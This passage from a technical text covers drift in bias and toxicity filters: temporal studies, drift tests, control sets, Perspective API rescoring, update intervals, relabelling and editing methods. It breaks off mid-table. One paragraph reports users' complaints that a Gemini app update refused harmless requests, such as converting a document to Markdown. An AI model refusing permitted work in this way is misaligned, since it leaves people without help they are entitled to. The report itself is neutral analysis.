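Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, made a cleaner comparison using 256,173 comments from a German newspaper's comment section. The comments dated from November 2018 to June 2020, and the newspaper's moderators had rejected about 6.5% of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the test period, which began in November 2019, and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole 20 months. They tested both classifiers on the same unseen comments. The classifier with some recent training data scored 0.632, and the other scored 0.590.

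The gap grew from 0.04 in the first month to 0.10 in the last, when the scores were 0.572 and 0.473. It widened most sharply in March 2020. "Corona" appears about 3,000 times in the comments from that March and April but never in the older training set. Only about a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test period, so a fully up-to-date classifier might have done even better.

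Justen and colleagues also split the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but little or not at all on earlier ones. This is more consistent with new vocabulary than with a change in the moderators' standards. If the moderators had changed their minds about familiar remarks, a classifier trained on their new decisions should have failed on the old comments too. New words mostly add to the old ones, because later news stories build on earlier ones.

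The result is suggestive but doesn't rule out norm change. The moderators judged each comment as it came in, so their labels reflect the newspaper's standard at the time. If they became stricter during the pandemic, recent training data would have reflected both the new strictness and the new words. Justen and colleagues distinguish changes in P(x) from changes in P(y|x) and think changes in P(x) are more likely, but the difference between two F1 scores combines the effects of both.

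Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, studied why some classifiers stay accurate longer than others. They kept the number of texts and the share of each label the same in every year, trained classifiers on texts from one year and tested them on texts from all the others. Even the best language model did more than 10% worse on tweets for and against gender equality when the tweets were five years newer than its training data. Performance on Amazon book reviews held steady over gaps of up to 18 years.

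The choice of classifier made little difference to the rate of decline, and the classifiers that were best at the start generally stayed best. Vocabulary mattered more. If U is the set of words in the training data and V the set in the test data, Alkhalifa and colleagues define

familiarity = |U ∩ V| / |V − U|

The ratio of test words that also occur in the training data to those that do not had a correlation with F1 of between 0.49 and 0.58 on the three collections tested. Book reviewers use much the same words from year to year, while people arguing about gender equality on Twitter do not.

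This is good evidence that language change can degrade a classifier even when the mix of labels stays constant. However, it doesn't show how fast norms change, because the labels came from the writers' own hashtags, emojis and star ratings, and nobody judged whether the texts were biased.

### Modern filters on old text

Filters can also fail on text older than their training data. In *ParsHate* (2026), a detector trained on recent Persian tweets had an F1 score above 88 out of 100 on tweets from 2020 to 2022, but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on tweets from 2013 to 2015. The German classifiers lost little performance on older text, perhaps because the gap was months rather than years.

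*Chronoberg* (Hegde, Paul and colleagues, 2025) uses 25,061 English books published between 1750 and 2000. Two modern detection systems flagged the sentence "Black should never be worn at a wedding" as hateful, apparently because of its first word. To estimate how common such mistakes are, Hegde and colleagues scored the pleasantness of words in each half-century. Of the sentences that one detector flagged as hateful, 59% had a positive score in the oldest books and 50% in the newest.

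These percentages are not error rates, because a writer can express contempt in cheerful words and the pleasantness scores come from present-day ratings of words used in similar contexts. Half of the flagged sentences had a positive score even in the newest books, so the age of the text can account for only the nine-point difference between the two figures.

Hegde and colleagues also trained language models on the books one half-century at a time, from oldest to newest. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. By the end of training, perplexity on the oldest text had risen by 13% for sentences whose words had kept their connotations, and by 34% for sentences with words whose connotations had shifted. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when developers train a model on new data. A model trained only on the oldest books had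 27% higher perplexity on the newest text, even for words with stable connotations. Predicting a word is a different task from judging a sentence, but a filter built on such a model would start with outdated word meanings.

### What a clean test would need

These studies all compare different texts from different dates, and annotators did not always label a text around the time it was written. Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not report who labelled the Reddit posts or when. The Singapore collection came out in 2023, so annotators may well have labelled all six years of posts at about the same time. If so, a post from 2017 has a label from the 2020s, and the yearly scores do not reflect any change in norms.

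To isolate norm change, researchers would have to keep the texts fixed and vary only the date of the judgement. Comparable people would label the same texts at several dates, with the same instructions and the same amount of context. For each text x, the quantity of interest is

P(y = biased | x, later date) − P(y = biased | x, earlier date)

If a filter matched the earlier labels better than the later ones for the same texts, new topics or slurs could not be the cause. To isolate the effect of language change, one group of people would instead need to label old and new texts in the same week.

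Researchers can't go back to 2017 to collect new labels, so to compare judgments across many years they have to take texts that people labelled at the time and have others label them again. Davani and colleagues did this with Jigsaw's old comments, but the two rounds of labelling differed in more than their dates.

Relabelling also picks up ordinary inconsistency, which arises faster than social norms change. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement was 0.98 out of 1 on tweets they labelled within a minute of one another, but only 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) likewise notes that judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions and depend on the conditions in which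 people make them.

A test for a changed norm therefore needs a second round of labels soon after the first, to measure how much labels change when the norm has not. Suppose people label 1,000 texts and repeat the task a week later. Thirty labels change from acceptable to biased, and 30 change the other way. Three years later, comparable people label the texts again, and 80 labels have changed to biased and 20 to acceptable. Inconsistency alone should change labels about equally in both directions, as it did in the first week, so the 60 extra changes to biased would be evidence that the norm had become stricter.

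## Telling whether the language, the norm or the filter has changed

If a filter that used to flag 2% of a chatbot's replies starts flagging 3%, the replies may have changed, perhaps because users have started asking about an election. The filter's supplier may also have released a new version without telling anyone. A change in norms would not alter the flag rate by itself, because a fixed filter keeps flagging the same texts, but it would make more of the filter's decisions wrong. An operator who mistakes one cause for another may pay for new labels when the problem is a faulty release.

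Operators have three main sources of evidence: statistical tests on unlabelled text, fresh human labels, and complaints or appeals from users.

### Tests on unlabelled text

A drift test compares recent text with older text to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no human labels, so an operator can run it every night. The operator first turns the texts into embeddings, using the same embedding model each time, because a new model would make the test report drift even if the text had not changed.

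Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this kind in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. They take some of the model's training data, a reference sample from the same source, and a sample of new data, and split each into batches. They then measure how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a new batch. The distance to the reference batch shows how much two batches differ when nothing has changed. A paired t-test checks whether the distances to the new batches differ on average from those to the reference batches. Tan and colleagues tried this on simulated numbers, but the same steps work on embeddings.

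There are several ways to measure the distance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one dimension at a time, which is awkward for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. The earth mover's distance is the least work it would take to reshape one cloud of points into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each sample to similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z)

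Here x and x′ are two older texts, z and z′ are two newer ones, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If both samples come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

This formula does not include the readers' judgement, y, so a drift test cannot detect a pure norm change. In one version of the earlier forum example, far more readers object to a phrase that is no more common than before. P(x) is the same, so the distances are too. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time will still raise an alarm only 5% of the time, however far the norm has moved. Tan and colleagues call a change in P(x) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(y|x) alone "real drift", and note that only virtual drift, or a mixture of the two, can be detected without labels.

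Language and norms probably often change together, because people who come to dislike a word also tend to use it less. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes label-free detectors as relying on this assumption. An alarm may therefore coincide with a norm change, but the operator can't tell from the alarm whether it does.

Many alarms also flag harmless changes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined 590,000 financial transactions in a fraud-detection dataset. 190 of the 428 recorded features shifted significantly between the earlier and later halves, yet models trained on the earlier data showed no consistent loss of accuracy. An election could similarly change what a chatbot writes about without making its bias filter worse.

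### Labels on old and new text

To detect a norm change, an operator has to ask people to judge the same texts again. The usual tool is a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the operator rescores with the current filter and has people relabel at intervals. The operator also needs labels on a sample of recent text, since a fixed collection contains no slurs that appeared after it was assembled. The table shows what to expect if only the language, only the norm or only the filter has changed.

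| What has changed | Drift test on recent text | Filter's scores on the control set | People's labels on the control set | Agreement between filter and people on recent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Alarm | Same | Same | Often lower |
| Norm | No alarm | Same | Different | Lower |
| Filter | No alarm | Different | Same | Higher or lower |

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. The company's experts label a "golden" set of posts. Engineers regularly run the same language model, with the same prompt, on a fixed version of this set. If the results change, the cause must be technical, such as a bug or a changed software component. They test the model on newly added posts too, to see whether it handles new content well. Pinterest also sends a random sample of each day's posts to human reviewers, according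 to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026).

When Pinterest changes a policy, experts relabel the existing set under the new rules and count how many posts move from one category to another. Tian and colleagues call the result the "policy delta". It shows the effect of a decision the company has already made, so it isn't a test of whether public opinion has moved. For that, an operator would need ordinary readers and unchanged instructions. (The published example also concerns adult content, where the line may move for different reasons than it does for bias.)

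The labellers should be comparable too. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 rated comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did, and that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than other racial groups did. If a labelling company replaces an older panel with a younger one, the ratings may fall even though nobody has changed their mind. Recording who the labellers are lets the operator keep the mix constant or adjust for changes in it.

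A control set also becomes less representative as new topics appear. Pinterest deals with this by training a small model to estimate, from a post's embedding, how likely the set is to already contain similar posts. Experts then label the posts with the lowest estimates. An operator who adds texts this way should keep reporting results for the original texts separately so that they can still be compared with earlier years.

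### How many labels a comparison needs

Small samples can easily hide a real change. Suppose a filter agrees with human labellers on 90% of recent texts, and the operator wants to know if agreement falls to 85%. If the operator draws a separate random sample in each period, the number of labelled texts needed per period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

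With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, n is about 680. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. If three people judge each text, each period needs about 2,040 judgements.

Smaller changes take many more texts to detect. A fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 texts per period. Checking eight regions separately for the five-point fall takes about 5,400. Relabelling the same texts takes fewer, because the differences between texts cancel out. If 7.5% of the texts go from agreement to disagreement and 2.5% go the other way, about 310 texts are enough to detect the same net fall of five points.

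Overall agreement can be misleading when bias is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot replies, if the filter with a threshold of 0.5 no longer caught any biased replies, agreement would fall only from 93% to 89%. A random sample of 680 replies would contain about 34 biased ones, too few to measure recall well. It helps to label extra texts that are more likely to be biased, such as those with scores near the threshold, and weight the results to reflect ordinary traffic.

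Checking too often causes false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied language models that companies use as judges to score their products' output. A common practice is to run a standard statistical test on the judge after every new observation. At the 5% level, this raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Monthly testing raises fewer false alarms, but twelve independent tests at the 5% level still have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year.

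Li's alternative resembles a series of bets. The operator keeps a fixed set of texts with human labels and has the judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. A running total starts at 1, and each rescored text multiplies it by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g equals g₀ on average, so the total has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often the operator looks. For a false alarm rate of 10%, for instance, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10. This version detects falling scores, and a second total with the sign reversed detects rising ones. (Running several totals together calls for a higher alarm level.)

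When the method had 200 labelled texts and rescored one after every five new items, it detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. It did badly with only 50 texts, rescored a quarter as often. In a test with a simulated change in the judge, a separate alarm for falling product quality usually went off first, so the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

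Bias filters have the same problem when a supplier can change them remotely. Li's method can show that a filter has changed, but it treats the original human labels as permanently correct, and Li acknowledges that the results become harder to interpret if the human standard drifts. An operator still needs new human labels to find out whether the norm has changed.

### Complaints and appeals

Complaints arrive quickly and are easy to collect, but a change in the language, the norm or the filter can increase them. Appeals, in which users contest a block, are a little more informative because somebody reviews them. If reviewers working from unchanged guidelines start upholding a larger share of appeals, the filter is probably making more mistakes by the existing standard. If users file more appeals but a smaller share succeed, this suggests that users object to the standard itself, although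 appealing may also have become easier.

A sudden wave of similar complaints after a release suggests that the filter has changed, since norms seldom change in a week. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that Google updated its Gemini app around August 26, 2026, with release notes that did not mention filters. Users then complained that the app was refusing harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a text format. The app's average Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 in the reviews that followed. This evidence is weak because angry users are more likely to leave reviews and the update may have changed other things. The blog also cites a report of similar filtering errors dated August 9, so at least some of the problem may have existed before the update.

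Complaints miss any bias that users can't see, such as the unequal advice to male and female data engineers. Operators can still use complaints to decide where to look. Pinterest, for example, adds user-reported posts to the pool from which it chooses new items for its golden set, and experts then judge those items.

### Perspective API: same texts, new scores

Perspective API is the best-documented case of a filter changing while the texts stayed the same. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help moderators with online comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that developers also began using it to protect their language models as such models spread.

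Researchers released RealToxicityPrompts, one of the best-known collections scored with Perspective, in 2020 to test whether language models produce toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts with Perspective in February 2023. They found that the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, which they describe as a 49% drop, although the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

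The comparison measures a change in the filter, because Perspective produced both the 2020 and the 2023 labels. The prompts were the same, so language change cannot explain the result. No panel of readers judged them again, so the result does not show that people had become more tolerant of rude language.

The largest individual changes look like corrected mistakes. The toxicity score of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and that of "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Probably nobody found either sentence toxic in 2020. Many of the prompts whose scores rose most contain swear words fused with other words, which the earlier version had apparently failed to recognise. A better classifier applying the same standard would probably produce both kinds of change.

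Part of the fall is probably also due to how the researchers chose the sentences. Most ordinary web text is harmless, so a search for sentences with very high scores will also pick up harmless ones that the classifier overrated. A later version that makes different errors will score many of those lower, even if it is no more accurate overall.

These explanations may not cover all 10,000 prompts. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent in the prompts that Perspective no longer rated toxic. Jigsaw may have corrected a bias against neutral mentions of these words, or its newer labels may have reflected a more lenient standard. A new panel of readers could show which version of Perspective is closer to readers' judgments today, but not how readers would have judged the prompts in 2020.

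The change also disrupted comparisons between language models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, measures how often models produce toxic text when they continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It scored each model's output once, when the model was added, and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs for all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic share only fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

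A similar problem affects research on reducing toxicity. A method called UDDIA had a published score of 33.2% for its worst outputs (lower is better), but the same text scored 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it a few months later. A new method that scored 30% in 2023 would have seemed to beat UDDIA, but only because the two scores came from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore every older model if the control set's scores change.

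Jigsaw announced some updates to Perspective in an online group, but said it could not tell users about every one. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) accept that retraining was justified because slurs and coded language evolve, but they criticise Jigsaw for not providing a changelog or letting users stay on an older version. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and, apart from 18 critical reviews, sorted them by how they used it.

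| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other detectors | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |

Filtering training data with Perspective is a particular problem when developers also use it to evaluate the resulting models. Because Perspective flags African American English too often, removing flagged text removes a disproportionate amount of that dialect, and the model learns to write less of it. Perspective then gives the model a good toxicity score, partly because the model produces less of the language that Perspective wrongly penalises. Evaluating with the same filter cannot reveal this mistake, so developers need human labels or an independent tool. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on published cases and do not measure the size of the effect.

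Nobody will be able to rescore a control set with Perspective after December 31, 2026, and the API's closure notice offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones. An operator who still relies on Perspective should score a control set with both the old and new filters before Perspective closes. The operator will also have to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

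Changing supplier may not solve the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", so the model behind it may change too. An operator can detect such a change by regularly rescoring the control set and saving the scores with the date and, where the supplier provides one, the version number.

### How often to update

Once an operator knows that the language or the norm is moving, there is still the question of how often to update the filter. Updating too often wastes money, and updating too rarely lets mistakes build up. A simple model balances the two. Suppose each update costs C and brings the filter fully up to date, after which the daily loss from outdated decisions grows by r each day. After t days the loss is rt per day, so over an interval of T days it adds up to rT²/2. Adding the cost of the update and dividing by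 T gives the average daily cost:

A(T) = C/T + rT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + r/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(2C/r)

If an update costs $20,000 and the daily loss grows by $100 each day, T* is 20 days. The operator then spends an average of $1,000 a day on updates and loses another $1,000 a day to outdated decisions.

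The monitoring data can be used to estimate r. Suppose a filter checks 20,000 replies a day, and its agreement with human labellers falls from 90% to 85% over 100 days. By the end it makes 1,000 more mistakes a day than at the start, so the daily number of mistakes has grown by about 10 each day. If an average mistake costs $10, r is $100.

A rough estimate is often good enough. In this example, updating every 10 days or every 40 days costs $2,500 a day, only 25% more than the optimum. If labelling, training and testing take 10 days, each new version is 10 days out of date when it goes live. This delay adds 10r, or $1,000, to the average daily cost but doesn't change the best interval. The operator would therefore gain more from speeding up this work than from adjusting the update interval.

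Research on other kinds of model supports an intermediate retraining interval. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that retraining every three to four weeks worked best on one sales dataset and every eight to ten weeks on another, so the best interval for one dataset is evidently a poor guide to the best interval for another. Shops also record their actual sales automatically, whereas the operator of a bias filter has to pay people to provide the correct answers.

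Another approach is to wait for signs of trouble. Dasari compared three ways of deciding when to retrain a model that stays fixed between updates: on a schedule, when the recent error rate passes a limit, or when a statistical detector called ADWIN finds a change in the error rate. In the main simulation, the correct label for a given input changed partway through, much as it does when a norm changes. The table gives accuracy after the change began.

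| When to retrain | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best except when the labels kept switching back and forth, where its disadvantage was not statistically significant. The error limit often reacted to random noise and used up most of its allowed updates before the change began. ADWIN frequently missed gradual change. Dasari also found that the system skipped every other update when preparing one took slightly longer than the interval between updates.

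These results may make scheduled updates look better than they are. Each method had a fixed number of updates, so early false alarms left none for later, whereas a real operator could run another. The simulation also used a simple linear classifier and supplied the correct label after every prediction. For a bias filter, late or missing labels would make the error-based methods even less reliable.

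*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that bases the decision on cost. It uses the past performance of a few models to forecast how well the current model and a retrained one would do, then recommends retraining if that would probably lower the total cost, allowing for uncertainty in the forecast. On six of seven datasets, it had the lowest combined cost of the practical methods tested. Drift detectors did worse when the cost of retraining was high because they don't take it into account. On electricity data, for example, one ADWIN detector retrained about once per run whether the cost was low or high. With perfect foresight, the best schedule was to retrain between five and six times when the cost was low and not at all when it was high.

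The square-root formula assumes that losses grow steadily, so it is unsuitable for sudden shifts. If a news event gives an ordinary word an insulting sense the day after an update, losses might jump to $2,000 a day. Waiting 19 days for the next scheduled update would cost $38,000, nearly twice the price of an extra one. A sensible compromise is to keep the schedule and add an emergency update when fresh labels show a sharp fall in agreement. Dasari suggests studying such combinations but did not test any.

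The formula also leaves out harms to which nobody has assigned a dollar value. An operator can count refunds, staff time and cancelled subscriptions, but these figures may miss a person who feels insulted and quietly leaves. Such omissions are more likely to affect small groups, who make few complaints even when the filter fails them often. If the true value of r is $400 instead of $100, the best interval is 10 days instead of 20. The operator's accounts would not show the error, because the missing cost falls on the people harmed.

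## Offline updates: relabelling, retraining and release

Most of the work in an offline update comes before any training. The team must rewrite the labelling guide, find people to apply it, and correct old labels that conflict with it. The team then retrains the filter, compares it with the old version, and releases it.

### The guide and the labels

The British developer who built a forum filter in 2012 now faces complaints that it misses "gammon" as an insult, blocks a queer reading group, and allows posts that call somebody "a homosexual". Her labellers accepted such posts in 2012, but most of her readers now find them biased.

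She starts with the written guide that her labellers follow. Under a new rule, "homosexual" as a noun for a person might count as biased except in quotations. Finding the gaps in such a rule takes less work on a small batch than on thousands of posts. For the benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators independently labelled a random set of posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31 of them. They settled 21 by discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10. Most of the disagreements across the whole benchmark concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, so a bias guide probably needs more of this testing than a spam guide.

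*CoPE* (2025) describes another way to find unclear wording in a policy. Its developers had a language model rephrase the policy, used an automated labelling system to apply both versions to the same texts, and read the texts whose labels differed. A mismatch can reveal a sentence that two careful readers would understand differently.

The developer needs annotators comparable to the earlier ones, or at least a record of how they differ, because a new panel can change the labels even when norms have not changed. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which collected five judgements per tweet, recommends against forcing offensive language into two classes. If three of five people find a post biased, the developer can store the label as 0.6 and train on it.

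Relabelling all 20,000 of the developer's posts, with three judgements on each, would take 60,000 judgements, or 600 hours of work at 100 an hour. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) calls such retrospective relabelling "often impractical". In *Case as Judge* (2026), the system's developers respond to a policy revision by using keyword search and a search for similar embeddings to find the stored cases it might affect, and moderators recheck only those. If the same kind of search returned 1,200 of the developer's posts, relabelling them would take 36 hours.

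Keyword search suits a rule about one noun but is much weaker for a rule about polite stereotypes, which may share no vocabulary. She can check for misses by relabelling 300 random posts from the 18,800 that the search left out. If none of those labels changes, probably fewer than 1% of the remaining labels are outdated, though that could still mean nearly 190 posts.

### Old labels that contradict new ones

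It is tempting to skip the relabelling and just add new examples. Suppose the 2012 data contain 300 posts that use "a homosexual" in this way, all labelled acceptable, and the developer adds 100 similar posts labelled biased. If the classifier can't tell the old posts from the new ones, it has to give them all the same score s. Training picks the s that minimises the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy:

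L(s) = −100 log s − 300 log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 100/400, or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the updated filter still passes all of these posts. The developer would need more than 300 new examples to raise the score above 0.5, whereas relabelling the old posts would push it towards 1.

Real posts from different years cover different topics, and those topics can separate the biased examples from the acceptable ones. The classifier may then wrongly learn to flag the noun only when it appears near recent topics.

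An operator should generally keep old examples and correct or delete the ones whose labels are out of date. Discarding all the old data would remove the contradiction, but it would also lose thousands of labels that are still right. In the Persian hate-speech tests in *ParsHate*, detectors trained on all years from 2013 to 2022 performed more steadily over time than one trained on recent tweets. Detectors trained on a single year did worse overall, apparently because they had too little data.

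### Four ways to change a trained filter

With the labels in order, the developer has four main options for training.

| Method | What it changes | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All weights, starting again from a general model | Highest, since all the data go through training again | Some verdicts that were right become wrong |
| Continued training | All weights, starting from the current filter | Lower, if she trains only on new data | Catastrophic forgetting |
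| Adapter | Small added modules, while the original weights stay fixed | Lower memory use and somewhat less computation | Forgetting while the adapter is active |
| Direct editing | A selected part of the existing weights | Low per edit, once the editing method is ready | Damage to unrelated abilities, which can build up |

For a small classifier with 20,000 posts, full retraining takes little computing time and is the obvious choice. The other methods matter more for guard models and chatbots with billions of weights. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) raises the usual objections that retraining a large guard model costs too much and that continued training on a new category makes it less accurate on the old ones.

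### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Continued training causes forgetting because each step changes the weights to reduce errors on the new examples, and the loss function doesn't penalise errors on the old ones. If the developer trained her filter further on 500 posts about "gammon", it might get worse at recognising racist abuse, because both tasks use the same weights.

Replay, the simplest remedy, mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the previous model. A loss function with both looks like this:

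L = average over new data of ℓ(x, y) + ρ × average over replayed data of ℓ(x, y) + β × average of KL(p_new(·|x) ‖ p_old(·|x))

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction error, and ρ is the number of replayed examples for each new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities for a text have moved from the old model's, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A very high β keeps the model from changing, which prevents learning as well as forgetting.

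Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, combined the two remedies. Companies that release a model rarely publish its training data, so the researchers replayed text from a similar open collection of web pages. With modest extra computation, this preserved the general knowledge of Qwen models while they learned tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and proposed having the model generate the replay text itself. Another kind of regularisation protects the individual weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. According to *MSSR* (2026), replay is more practical for large models, because it is hard to identify those weights reliably among several billion.

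When a norm changes, both remedies preserve outdated judgements along with good ones. If the old filter scores "a homosexual" at 0.2 and the score should be 0.8 under the new guide, the KL penalty on that text makes it harder for the developer to get the change she wants. She should leave such texts out of the penalty and relabel them before replaying them.

In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of classes that an image classifier had already learned, while its replay memory still held the old pictures. The old and new pictures then pushed the weights in different directions during training. A bigger memory, which normally helps, made the problem worse. Deleting the stored pictures of the affected classes and replacing them with new ones nearly matched the accuracy of full relearning,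 with far fewer labels. These tests changed the pictures but kept the class names. When norms change, the same text gets a new label, and the contradictory labels should, if anything, conflict more.

### Adapters and direct edits

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The operator can store many adapters in little space, and can undo an update by removing its adapter.

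An adapter's small size doesn't guarantee small side effects, because the product BA can alter every entry of W. Riemer and colleagues trained adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model and still saw catastrophic losses of ability after short training on small datasets. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights, on Brazilian medical guidelines. Average accuracy on tests outside the training material fell by 1.9 points after full fine-tuning and by 6.0 after LoRA. Adding replay to full fine-tuning reduced the loss by about half a point but lowered accuracy on one of the two tests of the new material by nearly six points. Earlier work had found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, so which method forgets less evidently depends on the task and settings, and an operator has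 to measure it.

There is limited evidence for bias in particular, and *PRIDE* (2025) notes that few researchers had used LoRA against identity bias. *Open-DeBias* (2025) inserts small adapters into each layer of a model, along with fusion layers that combine their outputs. Its developers trained it on a few categories of bias and report that it also works on categories it had not seen. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes a separate expert model, larger than an adapter, for each kind of harm, and a router that sends each text to the right expert. Adding a category then requires only a new expert and an updated router. This protects the other categories, but if the standard for an existing category changes, its expert still needs retraining.

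Direct editing changes selected model weights without ordinary retraining. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small editor networks to calculate the changes. Each example contains three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft", and a meaningless version with "fish". The editors learn to make the model assign equal probability to the first two sentences without changing the probability it assigns to the third.

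On gender, the edits reduced the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B preferred the stereotype from 72.25% to 49.18% (the goal is 50%). The three older methods that Xu and colleagues tested on this model all left the share above 65%. The edits harmed the model's general abilities more than their description of "little to no impact" suggests. The share of comparisons on the gender examples in which Llama ranked a meaningless sentence above a meaningful one rose from about 4% to about 18%. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, though other models and tests showed much smaller losses.

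Edits can also reduce bias against one group while increasing it against another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that methods that reduced a targeted stereotype frequently increased stereotypes on other dimensions, and suggests that models may be unable to separate racial bias from religious bias internally. An operator who edits a model to treat women fairly therefore has to retest it for bias on religion, race and all other dimensions.

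Research on correcting facts suggests that repeated edits are riskier still. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models output random punctuation after a series of medical edits with a method called MEMIT, and their scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests fell to zero. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most abilities after 100 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such collapses to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices that edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions kept models working much better through as many as 20,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that applying all the edits together preserves general ability better than applying them one after another. This favours an offline routine in which the operator collects corrections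 and applies them in one batch to a clean copy of the model. None of these studies tested repeated edits to a bias filter as norms changed, so it is unknown how many edits a filter could take before it stopped working.

### HateDebias: all at once or one after another

Operators rarely learn about every bias at once. *HateDebias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of removing biases one by one. It uses 23,276 English tweets with hate-speech labels and each author's age, gender, ethnicity and country. The researchers split the tweets into four equal parts with the same mix of labels and authors, and assigned one of the four attributes to each part.

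The static approach trained a classifier on all the data and removed bias on all four attributes together. The continual approach worked through the parts in sequence, removing bias on one attribute at each stage. Lin and colleagues ran all 24 possible orders and averaged the results. The bias score measures how unevenly the classifier flags harmless tweets from different groups of authors, averaged over the four attributes, so lower is better. Each row below is a debiasing technique, labelled with the researchers' abbreviation.

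| Technique | All at once | One after another | One after another, with replay and regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 6.17 | – |
| PGD | 4.37 | 5.90 | 5.94 |
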